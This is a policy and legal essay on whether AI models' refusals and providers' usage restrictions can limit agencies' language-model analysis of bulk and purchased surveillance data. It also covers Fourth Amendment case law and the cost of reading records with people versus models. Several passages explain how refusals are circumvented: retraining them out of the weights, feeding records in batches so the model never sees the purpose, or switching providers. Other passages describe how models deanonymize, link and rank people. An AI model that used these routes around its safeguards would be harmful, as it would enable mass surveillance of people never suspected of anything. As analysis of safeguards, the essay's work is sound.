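# Whether AI Models' Refusals Can Restrain the Analysis of Bulk Surveillance Data

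## The question: rules on collecting data, rules on using it, and refusals

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, disagreed over surveillance. The department reportedly wanted AI to analyse commercial data about Americans in bulk. Anthropic refused, and the department cut ties with the company. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* gives browsing histories and location data as examples of such data. Agencies buy these records from data brokers, firms that repackage information from advertising markets and other commercial tracking.

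The trade calls this material commercially available information, meaning personal data that anyone, including an agency, can buy. It is one kind of bulk data, which is a collection of records that can be searched or analysed and that covers very many people, most of them not suspected of anything. Governments also intercept bulk data and receive it lawfully in other ways, and they have long held more than their analysts could read. Language models can now do much of that reading cheaply, and agencies get the best models from a few private companies. The model may therefore decline the work, or the company may forbid it. It is an open question whether either restrains an agency that is determined to have its data read, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of refusal.

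### Collection rules and use rules

A collection rule limits what data an agency may obtain, such as the requirement to get a warrant before tapping a phone. A use rule limits what the agency may do with data it already holds lawfully, such as who may search it and why. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had a use rule for location data it had bought from phones in the United States. Its staff needed permission to search the data, and the agency told Congress in January 2021 that they had received it five times in two and a half years, according to Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*.

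American surveillance law consists mostly of rules on collecting data. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, was a response to officials breaking into homes and carrying off property, and it covers little beyond the search or seizure itself. Kerr (2011), a law professor, explains in *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law* that officials may use legally obtained information however they like, and he treats use rules as exceptions. For example, tax returns generally stay with the tax authority rather than going to the FBI for criminal cases, and grand jury material goes only to people working on the investigation. Even the collection rules may not cover purchased data, because under the third-party doctrine people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. Under the mosaic theory, gathering many facts can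 be a search even if obtaining each fact alone is not, which would restore protection for some of this data.

Kerr divides computer surveillance into four stages. First, an agency collects data. A machine then manipulates it, for instance by merging two databases or mining one for patterns, and no person has seen anything yet. Next, a person inside the program sees a result, as when a police officer looks up a driver's record. Finally, information leaves the government through a trial, a leak, or an arrest that lets outsiders guess what officials knew. Most of these stages happened in a single act when surveillance meant a person watching.

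He argues for shifting the law's emphasis to the later stages because computers can cheaply combine many records that each reveal little and derive a conclusion that once required a much more intrusive method. Collection rules are based on how intrusive it is to obtain each record, so they miss an intrusion that arises only when a machine puts the records together. Cheap processing also removes a practical limit on use, which matters more now than it did in 2011. When reading was expensive, an agency could hold ten million messages and read a few thousand, so the expense worked as an unwritten use rule. Once reading is cheap, only the written rules limit use. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* makes a similar point about the existing legal framework, which dates from a time when people did the reviewing.

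Kerr concedes that use rules have a drawback compared with limits on collection, because a government cannot misuse evidence it never had. He illustrates this with an imagined system that tracks subway passengers in 2030. The system catches a terrorist cell, but the FBI then gets access for serious crimes and ends up solving cases of mail fraud and tax evasion as well, and one employee uses the system to follow his wife. Use rules work only if somebody obeys them and somebody else notices when they fail, and both people usually work for the agency.

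A model's refusal would take effect at the second of Kerr's stages, between the stored data and the analyst. That is part of its appeal, because the law has few rules for that stage, and Kerr himself would allow the processing and restrict what comes out of it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has rules on both collecting data and using it. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their communications with Americans. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit procedures for choosing targets and for keeping, sharing and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), made up of eleven federal judges, reviews those procedures and receives reports of violations. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI collect the data, and the CIA and the National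 Counterterrorism Center also receive raw data. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the Director's office (ODNI), puts the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823, up from 291,824 in 2024.

ODNI stresses that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, since officials must justify each target separately. Although the collection is targeted, the resulting store is still bulk data because it also holds messages from people who wrote to those targets. Searching it with a term that identifies an American, such as a name or an e-mail address, is called a U.S.-person query. Such a query collects nothing new, as ODNI points out, so only a rule on use can restrict it. That rule requires the searcher, with narrow exceptions, to have a specific factual basis for expecting to find foreign intelligence. EPIC, a privacy group,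 calls these warrantless searches a loophole. Anthropic reportedly did not object to the NSA using Claude on Section 702 material, but did object to the agency using it on purchased data.

Section 702 lapsed automatically on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the orders' expiry date as 17 March 2027; in November Congress was still arguing over renewal.

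### What a language model does with a store of records

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so to apply one to millions of records, engineers write a program that feeds it the records in batches and saves the text it produces. The simplest job is extraction, such as pulling the names, places, dates and phone numbers from an e-mail into a table. The model can also summarise a month of one person's messages in a paragraph. It can use the tables to link records, for example by judging whether the name on a card receipt belongs to the owner of a phone that is at a certain address every night. It can rank people by scoring each against a description, so that an analyst sees fifty names out of a million. And it can answer questions about the whole store. When the analyst types "who was at both demonstrations in March?", the model writes the database searches, processes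 the results and replies in a sentence or two.

Linking is probably the step that changes most. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers took online profiles whose owners they knew and used a model to remove names and other direct identifiers. They then gave a description of each person to an agent, a model with access to tools such as web search, and told it to find the person's real identity. The agent searched the web, compared sources and inferred a name, which had previously taken considerable manual work. An agency with purchased data would start with much richer material. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the *Atlantic* reported that the Pentagon wanted to analyse records including search histories, chatbot queries, GPS movements and credit card transactions. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told Bang and Gallagher that models can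 also infer personality traits and likely political orientation.

Hardly any of this is specific to surveillance. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a session in which Microsoft's Copilot chatbot proposed surveillance uses for such models, mostly common language tasks such as summarising, translation and sentiment analysis. The author considered the session a failure, but the list is relevant here because a law firm sorting documents for a trial needs the same tasks done. A model can extract names from a batch of e-mails without being told whose e-mails they are or that four million more batches are waiting.

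### Four things that people call a refusal

In much of the public argument, people use "refusal" to mean several different things. In a model-level refusal, the model itself declines a request because of its training. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to turn down, and the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Every copy of the weights therefore includes that tendency, though anyone who has a copy can train it out.

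The rest are provider restrictions, which are limits the supplying company sets outside the model. A filter is separate software that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. Contract terms and usage policies are promises about what the customer will not do, and they block nothing by themselves. Ending service means closing an account or leaving a contract. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei says that his company, Anthropic, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

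All of these depend heavily on where the model runs. Members of the public mostly use a website. Businesses use a programming interface, through which their own software sends requests to the provider's computers. A classified cloud is a system approved for secret material, and the provider may see little of what happens inside it. Some models run on the customer's own computers, because the developer has published or licensed the weights.

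| | Who controls it | Website or programming interface | Classified cloud | Customer's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level refusal | The developer, then anyone able to retrain the model | Operates | Operates, unless the developer supplies a more permissive version | Operates until the customer trains it out |
| Filter on requests | The provider | Operates, and the provider can change it at any time | Operates only if the customer lets the provider run it there | Absent unless the customer installs one |
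| Contract terms and usage policy | Provider and customer, by agreement | Apply, and the provider can usually check | Apply, but the provider may be unable to check | A licence may apply, with nobody checking |
| Ending service | The provider | Takes effect at once | Possible, though a handover may take months | No effect on a copy the customer already has |

The February dispute mixed several of these. Amodei wrote about two uses that the company's contracts had never included, which is a question of terms. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* objected to negotiating individual uses, but also to the prospect of Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them, which concerns the model or a filter. A company could resolve one objection without resolving the other. For example, it could sign a contract that permits every lawful use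 and still deliver a model that refuses some of them.

An e-mail company that refuses to hand over its customers' messages is resisting the collection of data rather than its analysis, and courts can compel it to comply. Yahoo refused a government directive in 2008, during a gap between surveillance statutes, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court still held the directive valid, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

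### Four tests

How much a refusal restrains surveillance depends first on whether the model or the provider can tell what the work is for. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that a request to design a system for live face recognition across 500 camera feeds looks like ordinary engineering, even though a police state could use the result.

Recognizing a request's purpose helps only if the model or provider then declines, and the test of reliability is whether they do. In the same study, ChatGPT gave usable answers to 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, none of which used trick wording to get around its training.

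Durability concerns what the customer can do about a refusal, such as retraining the model or simply negotiating. Axios reported that by February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their usual user guardrails for Pentagon work.

The last test is substitution, meaning how much money, time and quality the customer would lose by switching to another tool. The official who complained to Axios about Anthropic also admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because its rivals were behind in specialised government applications.

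A bad result on one test can cancel a good result on another. Even if training made a model decline every request it recognised as mass surveillance, the model would still process the e-mails if it saw only one batch at a time. A contract term that no customer could negotiate away would restrain little if a rival's model did the same work for the same price.

*A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), which first appeared in the *New York Times*, says that technical guardrails cannot prevent mass surveillance, because they do not always work and AI systems can feed surveillance in other ways even when the guardrails work. That seems right, but few of the rules that bind agencies' use of data would prevent mass surveillance either. A refusal that an agency can get around may still reduce the number of records it reads, if it has to pay to retrain a model or use a worse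 one. It may also cause delay. The Pentagon's official said there would have to be an "orderly replacement" for Claude before any break.

It can also let people outside an agency learn what the agency wants to do. An agency can keep an analysis secret if its own cleared staff run it, but if it has to ask a supplier for permission, the supplier's executives and lawyers learn something about what it wants. Some of that may reach the public. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of warrantless surveillance, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence about purchased data in January 2024. Bang and Gallagher report that after Anthropic's refusal became news, he wrote to the company and three of its rivals to ask whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyse commercial location and browsing records.

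## Location records and purchased data: what the Fourth Amendment leaves open

Anyone who carries a phone leaves a record of their movements with the phone company, often with Google, and usually with some advertising firms. The police can learn those movements by following the person, ordering a company to hand over its records, or paying a broker. American courts have been ruling on the first two methods for about fifty years. They have said almost nothing about buying records, although purchases supply much of the data that an agency might want a language model to read.

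### Records in a company's hands

Modern Fourth Amendment law on searches begins with Katz v. United States (1967). FBI agents had recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth without entering it, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search. Since then, the law has treated officials' conduct as a search whenever it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime generally requires a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause. If the officials' conduct was not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict it, so most of the cases are about whether a search took place.

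Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the latest decision on location records, traces the third-party doctrine to two cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators got a man's cancelled checks and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily, its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline, because the caller conveys them to the telephone company.

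Movements in public had no more protection than bank records. In United States v. Knotts (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a car's cargo to help them follow the car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that tracking the car this way was not a search, since anybody on the road could have seen it. The Court added that different principles might apply if technology allowed much more sweeping surveillance.

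The third-party doctrine has critics on the Court. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubts that most Americans think the government is free to see the records their banks, pharmacists and doctors hold. But no majority has overruled Miller. In his Chatrie dissent, Justice Samuel Alito noted that card payments can show which church a person gives to, whether they have seen a psychiatrist, and which bars they visit. The Fourth Amendment still does not require a warrant for those records, though Congress has added some procedures.

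### How harmless facts add up

The mosaic theory arose from a drug investigation in Washington. Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine, and tracked his Jeep by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. In United States v. Maynard (2010), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia accepted that passers-by could have seen each trip. But it held that the month of trips as a whole was different, because no passer-by would see them all and because together they revealed things that no single trip did. For instance, the court noted that a woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little by itself, but more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later.

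The Supreme Court considered the same investigation in United States v. Jones (2012) and ruled for Jones on a narrower ground, that the officers had trespassed on his Jeep when they attached the tracker. But five justices, in two separate concurrences, thought that tracking of this length was a search even without a trespass. Alito, writing for four of them, reasoned that following somebody for weeks used to be so difficult and expensive that the police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect not to be followed for that long. Justice Sonia Sotomayor went further and argued that even brief monitoring can expose a person's politics, religion or sex life, since a single trip may be to an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer.

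In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how little location data it takes to single out one person. They used fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, without names. Each entry gave the hour and the nearest antenna. They picked a few random entries from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same ones. Four entries singled out 95% of the people, and two singled out more than half. Making the times and places coarser reduced these figures only slowly.

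Identifying the person behind a record still requires matching it with outside information, but language models have made that matching easier, so it is little reassurance that a broker has removed the names from its files.

### From seven days to two hours

Carpenter v. United States (2018) concerned a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores. Two wireless carriers were ordered to give the police records of the cell sites (phone mast antennas) to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, about 101 a day, each placing him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that the police had conducted a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine, partly because location records reveal far more than dialled numbers. It also reasoned that people do not share these records with a phone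 company in any normal sense, because they cannot use a phone without creating them. The Court stressed that the records exist for everybody and cover past movements, so the police need not choose a suspect before the tracking begins.

The Court in Carpenter required far fewer than 127 days of location records to find a search. One carrier's order covered only seven days, and the Court held that access to seven days of records was a search, without deciding about shorter periods. The ruling also did not extend to real-time tracking, "tower dumps" (lists of every phone that connected to a given mast), ordinary security cameras, or business records that happen to reveal location. The Court expressly did not consider collection for foreign affairs or national security, so intelligence agencies can argue that Carpenter never covered them.

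Chatrie settled some of this on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data on every phone inside a chosen area at a chosen time. They drew a circle of 150 metres around the credit union. Google searched its Location History service, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres. It gave the police an hour of unnamed data on 19 people, then two hours on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

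The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had searched Chatrie's location data, although Gorsuch reached that result by a different route from the other five. The decision changed three things:

- **Length of time no longer matters for phone location.** The government had asked for a grace period of some hours. Kagan answered that even two hours can show who attended a political rally or a gun show, and that the Court had never made protection depend on how much the police learn. In Katz they had recorded only 18 minutes of calls. She also argued that a short extract is no real limit when officials can choose any two hours they like from a complete record.
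- **Switching a service on does not give up protection.** Location History was optional, and the government said that only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan noted that Google prompted people repeatedly to turn it on and warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise. Besides, nearly everything on a smartphone requires the user to opt in to something.
- **A search of a place can be a search of the people in it.** In Carpenter the police already had a suspect. Here they had only a location.

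The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the appeals court. It also left open whether the evidence is admissible anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Most of the appeals judges had thought it was, so Chatrie's victory may not help him.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a concurrence that Sotomayor joined, recounts that the officers first asked Google for further data and account details on all 19 devices. The warrant would have allowed it, and they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In July 2025 Google moved Location History off its servers and onto users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. It had received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The move closed this source of data almost a year before the justices ruled on it. This was a strong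 kind of refusal, but it was possible only because Google held the data. A company that supplies a model to an agency with its own database cannot cut off the data in this way.

### Kerr's objections to counting

Courts traditionally asked whether each step of surveillance, such as an entry or a recording, was a search by itself. Kerr defended that method in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Under the mosaic theory, a series of lawful steps becomes a search at some point, which might come after a day or after a month, and Kerr did not think judges could say when. If the police track a car for three days, stop, and track it again a month later, a court has to decide whether to add the two periods together. It also has to decide whether to combine GPS data with phone records and a stakeout, and whether to combine what a local force and the FBI collected separately. Officers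 need to know the answers in advance, but new technology would keep changing them.

Kerr was also unsure what a warrant for a mosaic search would authorise, or whether a judge who found such a search should exclude the whole month's evidence or only the days past the limit. He preferred to let legislatures write rules of this kind.

Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, replied in 2012 with a draft statute that set time limits. The police would need probable cause to track a person in public for more than 48 hours in total, and less justification for shorter periods. These limits are arbitrary, but an officer can follow them. In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), David Gray and Danielle Citron proposed judging the technology itself rather than how much the police learned about each suspect. They argued that if a technology is capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance,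 every use of it should come under the Fourth Amendment.

Kagan's opinion in Chatrie comes close to Gray and Citron's position, and she reached it partly through puzzles much like Kerr's. If the grace period were six hours, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would a federal and a state investigation each get six hours? The Supreme Court avoided these puzzles by giving phone location no grace period. In dissent, Alito agreed that drawing lines by duration is awkward, but he said the majority had only moved the difficulty, because courts must now sort data by type. He could not tell why a warrant should be necessary for location but not for an Amazon purchase history, a list of Google searches or a log of Venmo payments.

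Alito seems right about that, and it matters a great deal for machine analysis. Chatrie settles Kerr's question about how long is too long, at least for phones, but not his question about which data to count together. A language model is most useful to an agency when it connects different kinds of records, such as purchases, searches and travel, and the Court has protected only one of those kinds. Judges would need the mosaic theory in its original form to protect the combination, with all the problems Kerr described.

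### Whether analysis can be a search

All of these rulings concerned officials obtaining information. If the harm lies in the finished picture, the search may take place when somebody assembles it, even from records the agency already has. In 2012, Kerr listed this among the points the theory left unclear.

The idea has some support. In Jones, Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and habits more or less at will, and aggregation happens after collection. Alito's argument from cost can also be extended. If the expense of following a car for a month helped keep the driver's life private, so did the expense of reading a million location histories. In Chatrie, Gorsuch relies on an old dictionary definition of "search" as looking through something to find something. That definition fits a program working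 through a database better than it fits buying the database.

In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court came close to treating the analysis of surveillance data as a search. Baltimore police had hired a company to fly planes that photographed most of the city during the day, and officers later used the stored images to trace people to and from crime scenes. The court held that the police conducted a search when they accessed the data, even though the images were already available to them. Another appeals court has suggested that searches of stored messages collected under Section 702 may need their own Fourth Amendment justification.

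The theory that reading lawfully obtained records becomes a search once the reader has learned enough faces considerable obstacles. Officials may generally reuse what they obtained lawfully, and Kagan repeated in Chatrie the old rule that a search is lawful or unlawful from the start, whatever it turns up. In practice, somebody also has to bring a case, and people seldom find out that an agency's software has combined their records.

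Limits on how officials later use information can help make a search reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Alito cites Maryland v. King (2013), in which the Supreme Court upheld taking DNA samples from people under arrest, partly because a state statute restricted how officials could use the records. But judges consider whether a search was reasonable only if there was a search, and the agencies that buy data maintain that buying it is not a search.

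### Why agencies say they can buy

Much of the location data on the market comes from phone apps. An app collects the phone's position and sells it or shares it when offering advertising space. The position is accompanied by an advertising identifier, a code that marks the phone without naming its owner. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used location data from the advertising industry to track phones, according to an internal document described in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026).

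The agencies mainly argue that a purchase involves no compulsion. Carpenter and Chatrie both concerned orders that a company had to obey, whereas a broker sells willingly. *End-Running Warrants*, an article on the Yale Law & Policy Review's site, quotes the official position that Carpenter does not require a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. The Fourth Amendment also restrains the government and not private firms, unless a firm acts as the government's instrument. A broker that gathered its data for advertisers, before any agency asked, probably does not.

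A 2022 report to the Director of National Intelligence, which Bang and Gallagher quote, found that agencies also regarded commercial data as "publicly available information" that they could acquire and analyse without a warrant. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has argued further that the data carry advertising identifiers, not phone numbers.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, call ICE's argument spurious because an advertising identifier can be traced back to a person. De Montjoye's results support this point. Laperruque and Ringrose also think *Chatrie* undermines the case for warrantless buying as a whole, because if people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone features, paying the company that ended up with the data should make no difference. They add that someone whose flashlight or prayer app quietly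 sells their location has agreed to less than Chatrie himself did.

The opinion in Chatrie never discusses purchases, and its wording could support either side. Kagan concludes that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" phone location records, and an agency that pays for access to a broker's database has surely accessed them. But at the start of her opinion, she says the intrusion happens when the police "demand" the information, which a buyer does not do. Gorsuch's approach might not protect people whose data is sold, either. He would treat Location History as Chatrie's own property, partly because Google's terms called it the user's information and let him delete it. Users of an app whose terms permit resale could have a weaker claim.

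The argument that the data are public looks weak after Chatrie, and the argument from identifiers looks weaker still. The argument that a purchase involves no compulsion is serious, and a court could decide it either way. Before Chatrie, Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) found that most government bodies had judged purchases a valid way around the warrant requirement, though a few had concluded that the Fourth Amendment applies. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*, written after the decision, notes that courts have still not directly resolved the question. Laperruque and Ringrose expect the courts to be slow, because agencies buy data in secret and the people affected rarely know they have something to challenge. The police obtained the geofence warrant in Chatrie in June 2019, and seven years later the courts have not settled whether it was valid.

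### The intelligence agencies' own rules

A panel of senior advisers to the Director of National Intelligence wrote the 2022 report, which the Director's office released in 2023. The report is strikingly blunt, given that the panel was advising the agencies that buy the data. The panel wrote that commercial data now include sensitive information about nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. It noted that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet phones, cars and web tracking had produced much the same result. Bang and Gallagher quote its warning that such data "can be misused to pry into private lives". The panel also found that the agencies did not know enough about what they were buying, and recommended that they inventory their purchases and adopt common standards.

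The Director's office answered in May 2024 with a policy framework for commercially available information, which sets stricter requirements for "sensitive" data. Broadly, this means data with a substantial volume of personal information about Americans or more than a trivial amount of especially private detail. Before acquiring such data, an agency is supposed to record why it needs the data and the privacy risks. Afterwards it should restrict who has access, set conditions for searches about Americans, and review whether it still needs to keep the data.

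Most of these are use rules, which is unusual in this area, and they apply at the stage where a language model would work. Their weakness is that the executive branch wrote them for itself. No judge approves them, whereas the FISC approves the rules for Section 702 each year, and a later Director can rewrite them without asking Congress. They do make agencies keep records that somebody could later inspect. Sherman (2026) reports in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the Director's office published its first public account in September 2026, with figures on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies acquire and some of what they spend. He points out that federal law enforcement has nothing equivalent.

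### What agencies have bought

By March 2026, the reported buyers of location data included the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Defense, the Internal Revenue Service and, within the Department of Homeland Security, CBP, ICE and the Secret Service (Brennan Center, 2026). The Brennan Center adds that ICE had recently bought access to the location records of hundreds of millions of people. Homeland Security's inspector general had already found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service failed to follow the department's privacy requirements when they bought phone location data. In July, Cushing (2026) described a leaked list of the surveillance tools available across ICE, including location data harvested from smartphones.

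The FBI's position is less clear. In 2023 then-director Christopher Wray told senators that the bureau was not currently buying location data derived from internet advertising, although it had done so for an earlier pilot project. On 18 March 2026 Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. FedScoop (2026) reports that Patel replied under oath that the FBI "uses all tools" and does purchase commercially available information, in ways consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. That act bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it generally does not cover a broker that got the data from someone else.

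Patel's quoted answer does not mention location, although the Washington Times (2026) presented it as an admission that the FBI buys location data. FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* cites a statement in which the FBI seems to raise the same objection. Patel did confirm that the bureau buys commercial data and finds them valuable, and he did not give the commitment Wyden wanted. At about the same time, the Defense Intelligence Agency also confirmed that it buys commercially available information, according to Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026), a campaign site's summary of reporting by Politico.

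### The bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying this kind of information from brokers when they would otherwise need a court order to get it. The House passed a version in April 2024 by 219 to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. In August 2026 a coalition that includes EPIC (2026) was still urging Congress to advance the bill. Wyden and Republican senator Mike Lee have also introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require agencies to get a warrant for such data, according to HotHardware's *FBI Director Confirms Bureau Is Buying Private Data To Track Americans*.

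Opponents of the warrant requirement think it would be perverse. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues that if data are for sale, the FBI should be able to use them against serious criminals. The argument has some appeal, since it seems odd to let a marketing firm see something that a detective may not. But the government, unlike a marketing firm, can arrest people, and the Fourth Amendment has always restricted the government in ways that it does not restrict private companies.

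If Congress passed either bill, an agency would need a court's permission to acquire new data, but the bill might do much less to limit analysis of data the agency had already bought. EPIC reports that the coalition also asked Thomson Reuters to stop selling CLEAR, a product that compiles personal records, to federal law enforcement.

### A refusal to do lawful work

Until a court or Congress acts, agencies will treat purchased location data as lawful to hold, and constitutional law does little to stop them from combining it with card payments and web searches. A supplier that forbids only illegal surveillance would therefore allow most of this analysis. To prevent it, the company must either refuse lawful work, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon reportedly asked for analysis of purchased data, or get the customer to accept a narrower contract, as OpenAI tried to do with a clause on such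 data. Bang and Gallagher quote Amodei's justification that such mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Cotton would presumably answer that Congress knows about the practice and has chosen not to prohibit it.

A model would have more trouble than a company in telling whether surveillance is lawful. Whether the police needed a warrant depends on how they got the records, and a table of times and coordinates looks the same whether an agency bought it or obtained it with a warrant. A model that declines only unlawful surveillance would have to rely on the user's account of where the data came from. If developers trained it instead to decline any request to reconstruct people's movements, it would refuse both an agency with a broker's database and a detective with a valid warrant for one suspect's phone.

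## What it costs to read everything: people compared with language models

Justice Alito wrote in United States v. Jones that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He joked that in the eighteenth century, only a very tiny constable hiding in a coach for four weeks could have matched a GPS tracker. Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) supplied cost figures for location tracking in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, and hoped their approach would help in judging other kinds of surveillance.

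They built on the work of Harry Surden, a law professor who argued in 2007 that physical and technical obstacles act as a kind of unwritten right, which new technology can remove quickly and without a vote.

### What it cost to follow a car

Bankston and Soltani imagined federal agents secretly tracking one car around the clock through a city and its suburbs. They estimated that an agent costs about $50 an hour, based on FBI pay, benefits and a 50-hour week. They left out equipment, which an agency can often reuse.

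| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device attached to the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The beeper saves some labour, but two agents still have to follow it by car. With GPS, the only labour is the few hours it takes to install and remove the device, so a month of tracking costs about 1/770 as much as it would with five cars.

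From these figures they proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. The rule fits the cases the Supreme Court had already decided. Beepers, which the Court allowed on public roads, were only about two and a half times cheaper than five cars, whereas GPS was nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper. The rule also avoids Kerr's objection to tests based on what people expect, that hardly anyone knows how common a given kind of surveillance is.

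One objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani answered that efficiency is welcome, but that a sudden, very large increase in police power needs a new legal limit to balance it. They admitted that the figure of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A harder problem is that they compared each technique with the previous generation of technology, so a series of ninefold price cuts might never break the rule, even though the total fall would be enormous.

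Their figures also exclude the cost of reviewing the data afterwards. That hardly matters for one suspect, since an officer can look through one car's movements fairly quickly. But an agency that has cheaply bought the records of millions of people still needs somebody to look at them, which adds a great deal to the cost.

*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes replacing the lost limit more directly, with a legal cap on the number of searches and seizures in a given period. Under current law, machine reading of data an agency already holds would probably not count toward the cap, because courts have rarely treated it as a search.

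### Ten million files

Suppose an agency has files on ten million people, and each file holds 50,000 tokens of text, such as messages and web searches. Language models process text in tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones, and companies charge by the token. The investment firm Bond cites OpenAI's estimate that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so each file has about 37,500 words, the length of a short novel.

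A person who reads 250 words a minute without a break needs two and a half hours per file. Ten million files take 25 million hours, or a year's work for about 9,600 agents if each works the 2,600 hours a year that Bankston and Soltani assumed. At $50 an hour, this costs $1.25 billion, or $125 a file. The hourly rate is more than ten years old, so the cost is probably higher now.

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026, prices a small model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens of input (the text it reads) and $0.50 per million tokens of output (the text it writes). The files contain 500 billion tokens, so reading them costs $50,000. If the model writes 500 tokens about each person, the output adds $2,500, bringing the total to about half a cent per file.

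Larger models cost more. The table repeats the calculation for several of them, using OpenAI's and Google Cloud's price lists. Google's prices are as of December 2026.

| Reader | Input / output price per million tokens | One reading of every file | Five readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $52,500 | $262,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $132,500 | $662,500 |
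| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 million | $5.25 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $2.1 million | $10.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $4.2 million | $21 million |
| People | $50 an hour | $1.25 billion | $6.25 billion |

These are standard public prices and assume that each file goes to the model in a single request. They leave out storage, the engineers who build the system, and the work of making the records usable. A model that reasons at length before answering also costs more, because Google bills reasoning as output. At Luna's output price, 5,000 tokens of reasoning per file would add $25,000. OpenAI charges 10% more on its endpoints for US government use, but takes 30% to 40% off Luna's price for jobs that can wait a few hours. An agency using a classified cloud may pay quite different rates.

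None of this changes the comparison much. Five readings by the most expensive model in the table cost about a sixtieth as much as one reading by people, a difference several times larger than Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb would require.

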